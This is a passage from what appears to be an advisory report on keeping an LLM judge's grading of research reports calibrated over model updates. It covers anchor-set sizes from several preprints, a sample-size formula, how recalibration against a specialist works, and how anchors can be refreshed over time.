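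The staff also have to decide whether to calibrate the new judge to the old judge's scores or to the specialist's. Matching the old judge keeps the July scores comparable with earlier ones but preserves the old judge's mistakes. If the new judge agrees better with the specialist, the foundation should regrade the earlier reports with it. Regrading 200 reports costs little compared with the specialist's time.

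### How many anchors to keep

The reported sizes answer different questions and use different units.

| Purpose | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a shift in average score (Sunkavalli) | 20 essays | Detected four of five shifts, each at least 86% of the time |
| Detect the smallest shift, 19 points out of 1,000 (Sunkavalli) | About 100 essays | Detected it 99% of the time |
| Correct a judge's severity (Sunkavalli) | 10 to 100 essays | 10 essays gave about three-quarters of the gain from 100 |
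| Classify the kind of change (Zhang and Yang) | About 200 calls | Matched the diagnosis on two later pairs of models |
| Attribute a change during continuous use (Li) | 200 anchors, one rescored per five items | Detected a new judge in 60 of 60 streams |

Sunkavalli's test uses 20 essays and averages three runs from each of the two versions, which takes 120 calls. That is closer to 200 calls than the number of essays suggests. Zhang and Yang used 288 calls to compare the two GPT versions on 48 anchors. They suggest a minimum of about 24 anchors for a judge that still works properly, or 144 calls at three runs per version.

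The number needed to detect a shift depends on how much individual differences vary. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the approximate number is

n = 7.8 × (SD of the differences / size of the shift)²

Suppose the foundation's total scores, out of ten, change between versions with a standard deviation of 1.2. Detecting an average shift of half a criterion takes about 45 reports, and detecting a quarter of a criterion takes about 180. A comparison using only 20 anchors could therefore show no significant change despite a shift large enough to affect some decisions.

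None of these numbers is a settled standard. The studies by Sunkavalli, Li, and Zhang and Yang are all preprints with one or two authors. Sunkavalli chose the monitoring and calibration tests after the main study, and Li simulated the streams from existing datasets. The three studies cover essays, research proposals, code, chatbot replies and summaries, so the foundation should start with about 50 of its own reports and adjust that number once it knows how much their scores vary.

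The anchors also go out of date. If the research assistant starts to write longer reports or the staff change what they accept as a source, a judge may still score the old anchors consistently while its grading of new reports changes. The staff can replace a few anchors at a time so that each set overlaps with the next, and have the same judge score the old and new anchors before retiring any.
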